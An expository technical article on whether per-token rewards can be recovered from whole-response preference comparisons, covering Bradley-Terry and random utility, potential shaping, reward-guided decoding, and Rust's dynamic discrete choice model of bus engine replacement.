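# Recovering Per-Token Rewards from Preferences: What Sequential Choice Econometrics Shows

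## Per-token rewards, preferences and what identification means

A per-token reward is a number that measures how much one token, a word or part of a word, adds to the value of a response. Developers of language models rarely observe these numbers. They mostly collect judgements about whole responses, in which a person reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one. Several training methods nevertheless infer a separate reward for every token from these judgements, and it is not obvious that the judgements contain enough information to do this. Economists have worked on a similar problem since the 1980s, in which they observe a person's series of decisions and try to infer what each period was worth to that person.

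A language model generates text one token at a time. It computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary given the text so far, a sampling routine draws one, and the program appends that token and repeats the process until a token that marks the end is drawn. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) describes the model as a sequential policy, meaning a rule that gives each available action a probability in each situation. The actions are the tokens. The situation, or state, is the prefix, which consists of the prompt and all tokens written so far. Since any token in the vocabulary can follow a prefix, the possible responses to one prompt form a tree, called the token tree, and a finished response is one path from the root to a leaf. The only randomness is in the draw of each token, because the current prefix and the drawn token fully determine the next prefix.

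*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual procedure for training a language model on human preferences once it has learned to write. Developers fine-tune the model on good examples, have it produce pairs of answers to many prompts, and ask people which answer in each pair they prefer. A second network, the reward model, learns from these choices to give any response a single score. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model towards responses that score well, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point. Rafailov and colleagues propose direct preference optimization (DPO), which skips the separate reward model and trains the language model on the pairs themselves. In both methods, people give one judgment per pair, though each response may be hundreds of tokens long.

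This lack of detail explains much of the interest in per-token rewards. When a 400-token response gets one score at the end, a learning algorithm needs many attempts to work out which of the 400 choices deserved the credit. A reward for each token would provide more information per attempt, so training could need fewer attempts. Per-token rewards would also help locate errors, since a sharp drop partway through a long calculation would point to the line where it went wrong.

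Economists usually have another purpose, to understand what people value. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of Denmark, which has long taxed new cars heavily and has changed the tax so little that researchers could not tell from past data what a lower one would do. They estimated consumers' preferences from car ownership and trading, and used these to compute the effects of other tax rates. They found that a lower tax on new cars combined with a higher one on fuel would leave most Danes better off, raise revenue and cut emissions. The comparable goal for text is to learn whether readers liked an answer for its frank opening or for the correct figure at the end.

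### Rewards on a token tree

A toy language with two tokens, a and b, is enough to define the terms. Every response is two tokens long. The first token gets a reward of 1 if it is a and 0 if it is b. If the first token is a, the second gets 0 whichever token it is. If the first token is b, the second gets 2 if it is a and 0 if it is b.

| Response | Reward of first token | Reward of second token | Return |
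|---|---|---|---|
| aa | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| ab | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| ba | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| bb | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The return is the sum of the per-token rewards over the whole response. Many models of choice over time give later rewards less weight by multiplying them by a discount factor gamma for each step into the future. In the toy language gamma is 1, so all rewards have equal weight.

Value and advantage look forward from a point in the tree. As Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) define them in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, the value of a state is the return to expect from there on under a given policy, and the advantage of an action is the value of taking it minus the value of the state. (Econometric models of choice use a smoothed version of value, which obeys the so-called soft Bellman equation.)

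Value and advantage both depend on the policy that writes the remaining tokens. If the policy chooses each token by a fair coin toss, the prefix b has value 1, the average of 2 and 0, and the prefix a has value 0. Starting with a is then worth 1 + 0 and starting with b is worth 0 + 1, so both openings have an advantage of zero, although their rewards differ. If the policy always picks the best continuation, the prefix b and the start both have value 2, so opening with a has an advantage of −1 and is the worse choice, even though a has the higher reward. Anyone who says a method recovers "the contribution of each token" therefore needs to specify whether they mean reward or advantage, and if advantage, under which policy.

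### The Bradley-Terry model

Bradley and Terry published their model in 1952 as a way to rank players who meet in pairs. In the form that *A Bayesian Bradley-Terry model to compare multiple ML algorithms* (2022) gives, player i has an ability w_i and beats player j with probability w_i / (w_i + w_j). For language models, responses take the place of players and the exponential of the return takes the place of ability. If G₁ and G₂ are the returns of responses y₁ and y₂, then

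P(y₁ beats y₂) = exp(G₁) / (exp(G₁) + exp(G₂)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(G₁ − G₂))).

The log odds equal the difference in returns. In the toy language, such a judge prefers ba to aa about 73% of the time (a difference of 1) and ba to bb about 88% of the time (a difference of 2), and splits evenly between aa and ab.

Developers fit a reward model by looking for the scores that make the recorded verdicts most probable. Each verdict adds a loss equal to minus the log of the probability the model assigns to it. The loss is 0.31 when the winner scores one unit higher than the loser, and 1.31 when it scores one unit lower.

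The formula may look arbitrary, but it follows from an account of choice that the economist Daniel McFadden developed in the 1970s, the random utility model. According to *The Scientific Contributions of James Heckman and Daniel McFadden* (2000), the background paper to their Nobel prize, each person in McFadden's account picks the alternative with the highest utility, and utility has two parts: one common to all people with the same observed characteristics, and one peculiar to the individual, which the analyst cannot see and treats as random. For a pair of responses, write

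U₁ = G₁ + ε₁ and U₂ = G₂ + ε₂,

where ε₁ and ε₂ are independent draws from the Gumbel distribution. This is a lopsided bell curve with a long right tail, for which the probability of a draw below x is exp(−exp(−x)). The judge prefers y₁ if U₁ is larger than U₂.

The calculation is short. Let A = exp(G₁) and B = exp(G₂), and suppose that U₁ takes the value u. Then y₁ wins if ε₂ lies below u − G₂, which has probability exp(−B·e^(−u)). The density of U₁ at u is A·e^(−u)·exp(−A·e^(−u)). Multiplying the two and integrating over every possible u gives the probability that y₁ wins. With the substitution t = e^(−u), the integral becomes

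∫₀^∞ A·exp(−(A + B)·t) dt = A / (A + B),

which is the Bradley-Terry formula. *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset* (2024) contains the same result for two responses to a prompt. With more than two alternatives the steps are the same, and B becomes the sum of the exponentials of all the rivals. Economists call the outcome the multinomial logit.

One choice in the derivation that matters later is the unit of measurement. McFadden's formula also has a parameter that multiplies all utilities and grows as the random terms shrink. Comparisons determine only the product of this parameter and the difference in returns, so a large difference under heavy noise can give the same choice probabilities as a small one under light noise. The formula above sets the parameter to 1, which means measuring returns in units of the noise.

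Psychologists such as Louis Thurstone, who proposed a random utility model in 1927, attributed the noise in choices to one person's inclinations varying from one occasion to the next. McFadden (1976), in *Quantal Choice Analysis*, points out that this is formally equivalent to drawing people at random from a population in which each has fixed but different tastes. The formula is the same either way, but the source of the noise matters a good deal for interpreting the result, because preference datasets pool the verdicts of many labellers. Rawat warns that the single score fitted to such a pool is not a neutral "human preference", because it depends on how the developers sampled and weighted the people who disagreed.

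The assumption of Gumbel noise is open to some doubt, though less for pairs than one might expect. Normally distributed noise leads to a different formula, the Thurstone-Mosteller model, as *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) notes. But Carson, Sun and Sun (2024), in *Random Utility Models with Skewed Random Components*, observe that the mirror image of the Gumbel, with its long tail on the left, gives exactly the Bradley-Terry formula when there are two alternatives, so comparisons of two responses cannot show which of these two distributions is right. With more alternatives, the two distributions give different choice probabilities. In an example with five pairs of running shoes, the least attractive pair has a market share of 7.6% under Gumbel noise and 3.2% under the mirror image, with the same underlying utilities. The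 mirror image also fitted better on each of six standard datasets. Modelling someone who picks each next token from a vocabulary of many thousands therefore requires choosing a distribution.

### Identification and estimation

Noise is one of two obstacles to recovering the rewards behind a dataset. Suppose 100 judges compare ba with aa. About 73 should prefer ba, but 68 or 78 would be no surprise, and the standard error on the inferred difference in returns is about 0.23. With 10,000 judges it falls to about 0.023. Estimation is the problem of getting good answers from finite samples, and more data always helps.

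The other is ambiguity. We can change the toy rewards so that the first token earns 2 if it is b, and after b the second token earns 0 if it is a and −2 if it is b. The rewards for responses that start with a stay the same. The return of ba is still 2 and that of bb is still 0, so every pair of responses has the same probabilities as before, and any number of verdicts would fit both sets of rewards equally well. But the credit for ba's return has moved from the second token to the first. Reinforcement-learning researchers call this kind of change potential shaping.

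A quantity is identified if unlimited data of a given kind, together with the stated assumptions, would fix its value. Lewbel (2019), in *The Identification Zoo*, found more than two dozen terms for variants of this idea in econometrics. To check whether a reward is identified, we assume the exact probabilities are known. McFadden calls them observable in the sense that observed frequencies approach them as repetitions go to infinity. We then ask how many different rewards would produce those probabilities. If more than one would, no estimator can tell which is true. An estimator may still return a single set of numbers, but the choice among the possible rewards then depends on something other than the data, perhaps a normalization or how the software starts its search.

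*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) uses a weaker definition of identifiability, under which a preference model is identifiable if infinite data suffice to find a reward function that leads to the same behaviour as the true one. A model can meet that standard without determining each token's reward, so a claim that rewards are "identifiable" needs checking before anyone applies it to single tokens.

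Identification also depends on assumptions about the judge's errors. A judge who never erred would rank ba above aa and aa above bb, but would reveal nothing about the size of the gaps. A Bradley-Terry judge errs more often when the gap is small, so the gaps can be inferred from the error rates. Skalse and colleagues prove that noisy comparisons of this kind are less ambiguous than noiseless ones when the judge can compare any fragments of a sequence, but they add that this advantage relies heavily on the exact form of the noise. If real judges err in a different pattern, the estimates will converge to the wrong reward differences as the data grows.

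### Choices at every step and comparisons at the end

Comparisons of finished responses are unusual evidence in economics, where researchers normally have a record of each decision and the situation in which it was made. For example, Rawat and Rust cite a study that used 110 million Google Maps trips to infer how travellers trade off time, distance and safety. Travellers choose again at every junction, and the analyst sees each turn. Skalse and colleagues remark that work in this tradition does not usually consider preferences between whole sequences, so its theorems need checking before anyone applies them to language models.

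In the toy language, step-by-step data would record how often a writer picks a at the start, after a, and after b. A writer who looks ahead may well open with b, which has no reward, because a reward of 2 can follow. The frequency of b at the start therefore reflects both the reward for b and the value of what comes after it, and the analyst has to separate them. A judge who compares ba with aa does not need to look ahead, because both responses are complete. The judge's choice depends only on the two total rewards, so it does not show where in each response the reward was earned.

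Preference training blurs this distinction. People supply comparisons, but the trained model has a probability for every token after every prefix, which looks like step-by-step data. Those probabilities come from an optimization that used the comparisons, and no person chose among the tokens. Rawat traces DPO back to McFadden's logit through the econometrics of sequential choice, and describes the recent work connecting the two fields as still emerging.

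The toy tree has six per-token rewards, because a writer picks between two tokens at each of three points. Perfect step-by-step data supply three independent numbers, one probability for each point. Perfect comparisons also supply three, because four returns have only three independent differences. With either kind of data, the other three equations needed to determine the six rewards have to come from assumptions.

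## What comparisons of whole responses can reveal

In the toy language, comparisons supply only three numbers about six rewards, and a similar shortfall occurs on every token tree. Comparisons determine some facts about the rewards exactly and give no information about others.

In the Bradley-Terry model, the log odds that one response is preferred to another equal the difference in their returns. Unlimited comparisons of every pair of responses to one prompt would therefore reveal all of these differences and nothing more. So two sets of rewards fit the data equally well if and only if their returns differ by the same constant for every response.

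Most of the differences are redundant, because the differences between one reference response and each of the others determine the rest. A prompt with M possible responses thus yields M − 1 independent differences.

### Potential shaping

To see which changes to the rewards leave these contrasts alone, attach a number Φ(s), called a potential, to every prefix s, and let it be zero for every finished response. Write sv for the prefix that results from adding token v to s. Potential shaping replaces each reward r(s, v) with

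r′(s, v) = r(s, v) + Φ(sv) − Φ(s).

Ng, Harada and Russell introduced this operation in 1999 and showed that it never changes which policies are optimal. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that the same family of changes arises when economists infer rewards from step-by-step choices.

Let s₀ be the prompt, s₁ the prompt plus one token, and so on up to the finished response s_T. The new return is

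G′ = G + [Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + [Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_{T−1})] = G + Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

The sum telescopes because every potential between the first and last states appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Since Φ(s_T) is zero, G′ = G − Φ(s₀). All responses to the prompt start from the same s₀, so their returns shift by the same amount and the differences between them don't change.

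With a discount factor gamma, gamma·Φ(sv) replaces Φ(sv) in the formula, and the sum becomes gamma^T·Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). Giving all finished responses the same potential leaves comparisons unchanged when there is no discounting, but with discounting, a shared potential other than zero would shift short and long responses by different amounts and so change the comparisons between them.

The table shows three sets of rewards for the toy language that no comparison can tell apart.

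| Prefix | Next token | Original rewards | Everything paid at the last token | Rewards of ba set to 7 and −6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (prompt) | a | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| (prompt) | b | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| a | a | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| a | b | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| b | a | 2 | 2 | −6 |
| b | b | 0 | 0 | −8 |

The second set has the same four returns as the original. It assigns a potential of −1 to prefix a and zero to the other prefixes. The third set assigns a potential of 1 to the prompt and 8 to prefix b, which lowers all four returns by 1.

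Shaping is also the only change with this property. Skalse and colleagues prove this for a general class of decision problems, but the argument is simpler on a tree. Suppose the return under r exceeds the return under r′ by the same constant k for every response. Only one path leads to any prefix s, so the total reward up to s differs between r and r′ by a fixed amount. The total reward after s must then differ by the rest of k, whichever continuation follows. Call this remaining difference Φ(s). It is zero once the response is finished. For any next token v, it also equals r(s, v) − r′(s, v) + Φ(sv), and rearranging gives the shaping formula.

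It is now possible to count what is lost. With K tokens in the vocabulary and responses of exactly T tokens, there are

1 + K + K² + … + K^(T−1) = (K^T − 1)/(K − 1)

unfinished prefixes. Each has K rewards, which makes K(K^T − 1)/(K − 1) rewards altogether. The K^T responses yield K^T − 1 contrasts. Subtracting the contrasts from the rewards leaves (K^T − 1)/(K − 1), or one free number for each unfinished prefix, which is its potential. In the toy language K and T are both 2, so there are 6 rewards, 3 contrasts and 3 free numbers: the potentials of the prompt, of a and of b. Responses of varying length do not change the pattern. A tree with N unfinished prefixes has KN rewards, (K − 1)N contrasts and N free numbers.

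The whole tree has only one free number for every K rewards. With a vocabulary of 50,000 and responses of two tokens, for example, it has about 2.5 billion rewards and 50,001 free numbers. But a single response has as many free numbers as rewards, because a response of T tokens passes through T unfinished prefixes, each with its own potential. An analyst can choose the potential of the last unfinished prefix to give the final token any reward, then choose the potential of the prefix before it to set the previous token's reward, and so on back to the prompt. Any list of T numbers is therefore a possible list of rewards for the tokens of any one response, provided the rewards elsewhere in the tree adjust. Even if the response's return is held fixed, it can be divided among the tokens in any way.

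Comparisons of whole responses can still reveal some differences between token rewards. When two responses differ only in their last token, the difference in their returns is the difference between those two tokens' rewards, so the return for b followed by a is 2 higher than for b followed by b in every column of the table. Earlier in a response, the reward gap between two candidate tokens v and w shifts by Φ(sv) − Φ(sw) and can take any value.

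Skalse and colleagues show that shaping lowers the value of a state and the value of each action in it by the same Φ(s), so the advantage, which is the difference between them, does not change. Comparisons of whole responses therefore determine the advantage of every token under any policy the analyst specifies. Under the fair coin, for example, both openings have an advantage of zero in all three columns of the table. The distinction between advantage and reward also matters for the log-ratio rewards of models trained with DPO.

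### Scores for unfinished responses

The ambiguity matters in practice for methods that use a reward model while a response is still being written. In reward-guided text generation, the language model stays frozen. At each step, the decoder adds each candidate token's log probability to beta times the reward model's score for the text so far with that token appended, then picks a token based on these totals. The reward model is usually trained on comparisons of finished responses, but the decoder applies it to unfinished ones.

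Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024) prove in *A Critical Look at Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* that a reward model trained this way may give unfinished responses any score. They treat the score of a fragment as the sum of its tokens' rewards, so the full-sequence scores supply fewer equations than there are unknowns. This count shows that the rewards are not fully determined, but not which quantities are free. The shaping formula shows that the scores of unfinished prefixes are free, because it changes the score of a prefix s by Φ(s) − Φ(s₀), and an analyst can choose Φ(s) separately for every unfinished prefix.

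Rashid and colleagues give the example of a reward model that assigns zero to every token except the last, which receives the whole return. This reward model fits the comparisons perfectly, but a decoder that relies on it follows the frozen model until the final token, because the reward model adds zero to every candidate before then.

In the toy language, sets of rewards that fit the same verdicts can lead the decoder to choose very differently. Suppose the frozen model picks each token by a fair coin toss and beta is 1. The decoder then opens with "a" 73% of the time under the original rewards, 50% under the rewards paid at the last token, and 0.1% under the rewards in the last column. A decoder that instead weighted each opening by the returns of all the finished responses it could lead to would open with "a" 39% of the time under all three. Rashid and colleagues note that this calculation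 is infeasible for real text because the number of possible continuations grows exponentially with length, and they train on partial sequences instead.

Their theorem concerns what a reward model may do, and a trained network might still score fragments sensibly. Rashid and colleagues tested this on 40 pairs of summaries of Reddit posts. They cut a quarter of the pairs to 25% of their length, a quarter to 50% and a quarter to 75%, and left the rest whole. Two people then picked the more promising summary in each pair. Excluding ties, a reward model trained on full summaries matched their choices on 80% of the whole pairs, but on only 50%, 43% and 50% of the pairs at the three shorter lengths, which is about chance. These figures are very rough because there were only about ten pairs at each length. People may also find partial summaries hard to judge, so the reward model may not be the only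 cause of the low agreement.

### Noisy judges, consistent judges and fragments

Skalse and colleagues work out how much ambiguity about the reward remains under several kinds of comparison. Unlike in a token tree, trajectories in their setting never end and the discount factor is below 1, although a trajectory may reach a terminal state, where it stays and earns nothing. For a Bradley-Terry judge who compares whole trajectories from their starting states, they prove that the data determine the reward up to two kinds of change. One is potential shaping, with a potential of zero at every terminal state and the same value k at every starting state. The other is any change to the reward of a step that no trajectory can reach. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the version of shaping for a fixed number of steps, with a potential of zero after the last step, but applies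 it to demonstrations of behaviour.

Every step in a full token tree is reachable, but most steps never appear in a real dataset because developers collect comparisons only of responses that some model has produced. These comparisons place no constraint on the rewards of tokens that don't appear in any of those responses.

Exact scores would help little. Skalse and colleagues show that if a judge reported the numerical return of every response, k would have to be zero, but all the other potentials would stay free. In the toy language, four known returns would constrain six unknown rewards, leaving two free numbers.

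A judge who never errs reveals only the order of the returns, so returns of 100, 1, 1 and 0 for ba, aa, ab and bb would produce the same verdicts as 2, 1, 1 and 0. Skalse and colleagues prove that a noiseless ranking cannot distinguish reward functions that differ only by shaping and multiplication of all rewards by a positive constant. They note that in some environments, as in this example, it also cannot distinguish reward functions that differ in other ways.

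Choices between gambles would show how far apart the returns are. If the judge is indifferent between aa for certain and a coin toss between ba and bb, then aa's return lies halfway between the other two. With enough such choices, only shaping, the overall scale and the rewards at unreachable steps remain unknown.

Comparing fragments would resolve the ambiguity completely if people could do it in the way the theorem requires. Skalse and colleagues let a Bradley-Terry judge compare a single step with an empty fragment, which has a return of zero, so the log odds in favour of the step equal its reward. For text, a reader would have to decide whether a particular token after a particular prefix is better than no token, while ignoring everything that might come next. A reader may not be able to give a meaningful answer about a word such as "the".

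### Levels across prompts

Skalse and colleagues require k to be the same at every starting state because their judge can compare trajectories with different starting points. Preference datasets for language models normally pair two responses to the same prompt, so each prompt can have its own constant, and the ambiguity is larger than in their theorem. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) includes a short proof that adding any function of the prompt to the reward leaves every Bradley-Terry probability unchanged.

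Suppose a reward model gives two answers about tax law scores of 3 and 2, and two answers about gardening scores of 1 and 0. Scores of 101 and 100 for the gardening answers would fit the comparisons behind the model equally well. The higher scores for tax law are therefore no evidence that those answers are better, and averaging such scores over different sets of prompts can be misleading. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) removes the ambiguity by convention, selecting one centred reward from each class of equivalent ones. This provides the definite numbers an algorithm requires, but it doesn't show whether the tax answers are better than the gardening answers.

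### Working with the whole set of rewards

Many rewards can fit the same data. In *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) criticise the common practice of picking one of these arbitrarily and treating it as the true reward. They instead consider every reward consistent with the feedback, which they call the feasible set, and choose the answer whose largest possible error over that set is smallest.

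Lazzati and Metelli illustrate this with a simulated person, Alice, who attaches values to three kinds of item on a three-lane road. The task is to estimate how much more she would gain from always steering right than from always steering left. The true difference is 0.39. Six pieces of feedback, three of them comparisons of trajectories, leave a feasible set of rewards, for which the difference ranges from −0.62 to 1.02. Their method returns the midpoint, 0.20, which can be wrong by at most 0.82. An estimate from an arbitrary reward in the set could be wrong by as much as 1.64.

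Their method relies on bounded rewards, because without bounds the potentials and the worst-case error could grow without limit. Suppose an analyst of the toy language knows that all six rewards lie between 0 and 2. The rewards after prefix b must then be exactly 2 and 0, because the gap between them is 2, the whole permitted range. But the reward for opening with a minus the reward for opening with b could still be anything from −1 to 1. The robust estimate of that difference is 0, with a worst-case error of 1, so the analyst cannot tell which opening has the higher reward.

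The feasible set can also grow when the judge has several aims. In *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) let a judge answer that two alternatives are equally good, or that they are incomparable because each is better on a different objective. They assume that rewards are linear in known features, a strong restriction that removes the shaping ambiguity when there is one objective and the comparisons are varied enough. With two objectives, the comparisons determine both except for which is which and the scale of the conflict between them. With three or more, infinitely many rotations of the objectives fit the same answers. The comparisons identify the sum of the objectives in every case, and Drago and colleagues prove that a policy best for the sum under the learned rewards is also best under the true ones.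 For text, this would mean learning how good an answer is overall without learning how much of that came from accuracy, tone or brevity.

*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) also guards against a set of rewards for each prompt, but its set surrounds the scores of a trained reward model. The developer chooses the radius according to how far the model can be trusted. Better data would justify a smaller radius, but no number of additional comparisons of whole responses would shrink the family of rewards that shaping generates.

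### When the noise is unknown

Everything so far assumes that the analyst knows the link function, the rule that turns a difference in returns into a probability. Gumbel noise of known scale gives the Bradley-Terry link, which lets the analyst read a 73% preference as a return difference of 1. In *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, Kallus (2025) drops this assumption and lets the link be any function F that rises from 0 to 1 as the difference grows.

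The scale of the returns is then unknown, as it is whenever the size of the noise is unknown. With few responses, the relative sizes of the gaps between returns are uncertain too. Take three responses with returns of 0, 1 and 3. Under the Bradley-Terry link, the gaps of 1, 2 and 3 give preferences of 73%, 88% and 95%. An analyst who knows only that F is increasing can conclude that the second gap is larger than the first and that the third is their sum. The second could be 1% larger than the first or a thousand times larger, because in either case some increasing F would produce the same three percentages.

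Richer data can fix the relative sizes again. Kallus's condition is that the dataset contains triples of responses whose gaps cover all the relevant combinations of sizes, with comparisons of all three pairs in each triple. Suppose one analysis assigns gaps u and v to neighbouring pairs in a triple, and the true gaps are m(u) and m(v) for some increasing function m. The gap between the outer two responses must then satisfy

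m(u + v) = m(u) + m(v).

This is Cauchy's functional equation, and its only increasing solutions are straight lines through the origin, so the estimated gaps are correct up to a single scale factor. That is enough for Kallus's purpose of finding the best policy within a fixed distance of a reference model, because neither the scale nor a constant for each prompt changes which policy is best.

The same additivity lets an analyst test a proposed link. If the noise in the last example were normal, preferences of 73% and 88% would imply a preference of about 96.4% for the outer pair, whereas the Bradley-Terry link gives 95.3%. Unlimited data would distinguish the two links, but detecting such a small difference takes well over a thousand verdicts on that pair alone. Some patterns also rule out every link of this kind. If most judges prefer y₁ to y₂, y₂ to y₃ and y₃ to y₁, no assignment of returns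 can reproduce their verdicts. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) examines which preferences a Bradley-Terry model can represent, a question that comes before interpreting its scores.

*Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data* (2026) proposes learning the link along with the scores, using isotonic regression, which finds the best-fitting curve that never decreases. This can protect against a badly chosen noise distribution. It doesn't help determine how a return divides among tokens, because the link acts only on differences between whole returns. An unknown link adds to the token-level ambiguity. In the toy language, the scale is then unknown along with the three potentials, which leaves four free numbers among six rewards.

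## Dynamic discrete choice: what step-by-step decisions reveal

A record of every decision in a sequence seems to contain much more information than a verdict on the finished result, because it shows which option a person took at each point and which ones they passed over. Econometricians model such records with dynamic discrete choice, a framework that assumes people look ahead and infers the utility they get in each period from their choices. The standard example is Rust (1987), *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines*.

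Harold Zurcher was superintendent of maintenance at the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin. Each month he could keep a bus's engine and maintain it as usual, or replace it with a rebuilt one for about $8,000. Rust had odometer readings and maintenance diaries for 162 buses, covering up to ten years. He wanted to infer the costs behind Zurcher's decisions, including costs that don't appear in the company's accounts, such as the goodwill lost when a bus breaks down.

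Zurcher replaced some engines at about 82,000 miles and others at about 387,000, so he was not simply replacing every engine that reached a certain mileage. That would have been the best policy if mileage fully described an engine's state. A common way to account for such variation is to add a random error to the predicted decision. Rust objects that this is inconsistent, because the analyst first derives behaviour by assuming that the person optimizes, then lets the person depart from the optimum at random. He instead assumes that Zurcher saw things the analyst cannot see.

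The reward for action a in state s is therefore r(s, a) + ε(a), where ε(a) is a private shock. For a bus with mileage x since its last new engine, the two rewards are

keep: −c(x) + ε(keep)

replace: −RC − c(0) + ε(replace),

where c(x) is the monthly operating cost and RC the cost of replacement. A very negative ε(keep) might be a component failure that sends the bus to the shop. A very negative ε(replace) might mean that all the service bays are full. Zurcher knows both shocks and simply picks the better action, so his choices look random only to the analyst.

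Two assumptions about the shocks make the model workable. Conditional independence means that

p(s′, ε′ | s, ε, a) = q(ε′ | s′) · p(s′ | s, a),

so this month's shocks affect next month only through the action Zurcher takes. If a failing part makes May a bad month and he keeps the engine, the model carries nothing into June except the mileage. Rust admits that this is a strong assumption. He also assumes that the shocks are independent draws from the Gumbel distribution, which gave the Bradley-Terry formula for pairs of responses. Here the distribution sits 0.577 further left, so that the average shock is zero.

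### The soft Bellman equation

Let Q(s, a) be the long-run value of an action, leaving out the current shock:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + gamma·E[V(s′)].

V(s′) is the expected value of the next state before its shocks are known. In any state s, the decision maker picks the action with the largest Q(s, a) + ε(a), so V(s) is the expected value of that maximum.

With Gumbel shocks, the expected maximum has a simple formula. The maximum lies below x only if every Q(s, a) + ε(a) does, and the probability of this is

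∏ₐ exp(−exp(−(x − Q(s, a) + 0.577))) = exp(−e^(−(x + 0.577)) · Σₐ exp Q(s, a)).

This is the same Gumbel distribution shifted to the right by log Σₐ exp Q(s, a). Its mean is therefore V(s) = log Σₐ exp Q(s, a), and substituting the definition of Q gives the soft Bellman equation:

V(s) = log Σₐ exp(r(s, a) + gamma·E[V(s′)]).

The equation is "soft" because the log of a sum of exponentials is a smoothed maximum. Kang (2026) notes in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* that this smoothed maximum is at least the largest Q and exceeds it by at most the log of the number of actions.

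The probability of each action follows from the integral behind the Bradley-Terry formula, with long-run values in place of returns:

π(a | s) = exp Q(s, a) / Σ_b exp Q(s, b) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)).

Econometricians call these the conditional choice probabilities. For a language model, they are the next-token probabilities.

On a token tree the next prefix is certain, so the expectation drops out of the equation. A finished response has a value of zero, so we can solve the equation from the leaves back to the prompt. In the toy language with its original rewards and no discounting, both tokens after a have a reward of 0, so V(a) = log(1 + 1) = 0.69. After b, the rewards are 2 and 0, so V(b) = log(e² + 1) = 2.13. Adding the immediate rewards of 1 for a and 0 for b, opening with a is worth 1.69 and opening with b is worth 2.13. The writer therefore opens with b 61% of the time.

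The bus problem has no last month, so Rust could not find V by working backward from the end. He divided mileage into 90 intervals and had a computer search for the V that satisfies the equation, given a trial set of costs. An outer search then adjusted the costs to make Zurcher's recorded decisions as probable as possible, solving for V again at each trial. This method is called the nested fixed point algorithm. Each trial took about four minutes on an IBM PC.

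Rust estimated the replacement cost at 9.76 units of noise from 8,156 monthly observations, using a discount factor of 0.9999 and operating costs that rise linearly with mileage. The actual average replacement cost for these buses was $8,062, so one unit is worth about $826. At that rate, an engine with 200,000 miles cost about $87 a month more to run than a new one. In *Was Harold Zurcher Myopic After All?*, Ferrall (2023) resolved some discrepancies in how the archives had transformed the data and replicated Rust's 12 sets of estimates.

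### The Hotz-Miller inversion

Rust's algorithm goes from trial rewards to choice probabilities. In 1993, Joseph Hotz and Robert Miller showed how to work in the other direction. Taking logs of the choice probabilities for two actions in the same state and subtracting gives

log π(a | s) − log π(b | s) = Q(s, a) − Q(s, b).

V(s) cancels when we compare two actions in the same state, so the choice probabilities give the difference between the actions' long-run values but never the levels. For example, if a writer opens with b 61% of the time and with a 39% of the time, b's long-run value is 0.43 higher than a's. The writer would behave the same way if both values were 100 higher.

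The missing levels might seem harmless to someone who only wants to compare two tokens after the same prefix. But a long-run value includes what comes next, and on a token tree the difference in rewards is

r(s, a) − r(s, b) = [Q(s, a) − Q(s, b)] − gamma·[V(sa) − V(sb)].

The last bracket compares the levels of two different prefixes, and the inversion cannot supply that comparison. In the toy language, the long-run values favour b by 0.43 because its better continuations add 1.43 and its lower reward subtracts 1. An analyst who sees only the 0.43 cannot separate the effect of the continuations from that of the reward.

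The inversion formula also depends on the shock distribution. *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes* (Magnac and Thesmar, 2002) uses a general version that works for any known distribution. If someone picks one of two actions 73% of the time, the difference in long-run values is 1.00 under Gumbel shocks and about 1.12 under normal shocks with the same variance.

### How many rewards fit the same choices

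A model with S states and K actions in each has KS unknown rewards. The choice probabilities in each state sum to one, so the data provide only (K − 1)S independent numbers, which is S too few. The bus problem, with 90 mileage intervals and two actions, has 180 unknown rewards but only 90 independent probabilities.

Rust could still produce estimates because his assumptions about costs left only two unknowns in the rewards, the replacement cost and the slope of the operating cost. The data did little to confirm that operating cost rises in a straight line. He also tried quadratic, cubic, square-root and other curves, and his tests could not reject any of those he managed to fit. He chose between them based partly on simplicity and his knowledge of bus maintenance.

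On a token tree, step-by-step choices therefore leave one free number for each unfinished prefix, the same number as comparisons of whole responses leave. These counts assume that the analyst knows the discount factor, the shock distribution and the transition probabilities. Transitions are deterministic for text, but Rust had to estimate how bus mileage grows and assume that Zurcher's expectations were correct.

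The free numbers are again the potentials, but when the next state is uncertain, the shaping formula uses its expected potential. Kang proves that shaping lowers V(s) and the long-run value of every action in s by the same Φ(s), so the choice probabilities do not change.

To prove the converse, suppose two rewards r and r′ lead to the same choice probabilities. Since log π(a | s) = Q(s, a) − V(s), the first reward must satisfy

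r(s, a) = log π(a | s) + V(s) − gamma·E[V(s′)],

and the second satisfies the same equation with V′ in place of V. Subtracting one from the other cancels the log-probability and leaves a shaping term with Φ = V − V′. Shaping is therefore the only ambiguity, provided that the discount factor, shocks and transitions are known.

Rust published the general non-identification result in 1994, and Magnac and Thesmar worked out exactly how much the data leave undetermined. In their two-period model, an analyst has to fix the shock distribution, the discount factor, and both the current utility and the future value of one reference action. Exactly one set of utilities for the other actions then fits the data, but under different assumptions another set fits equally well.

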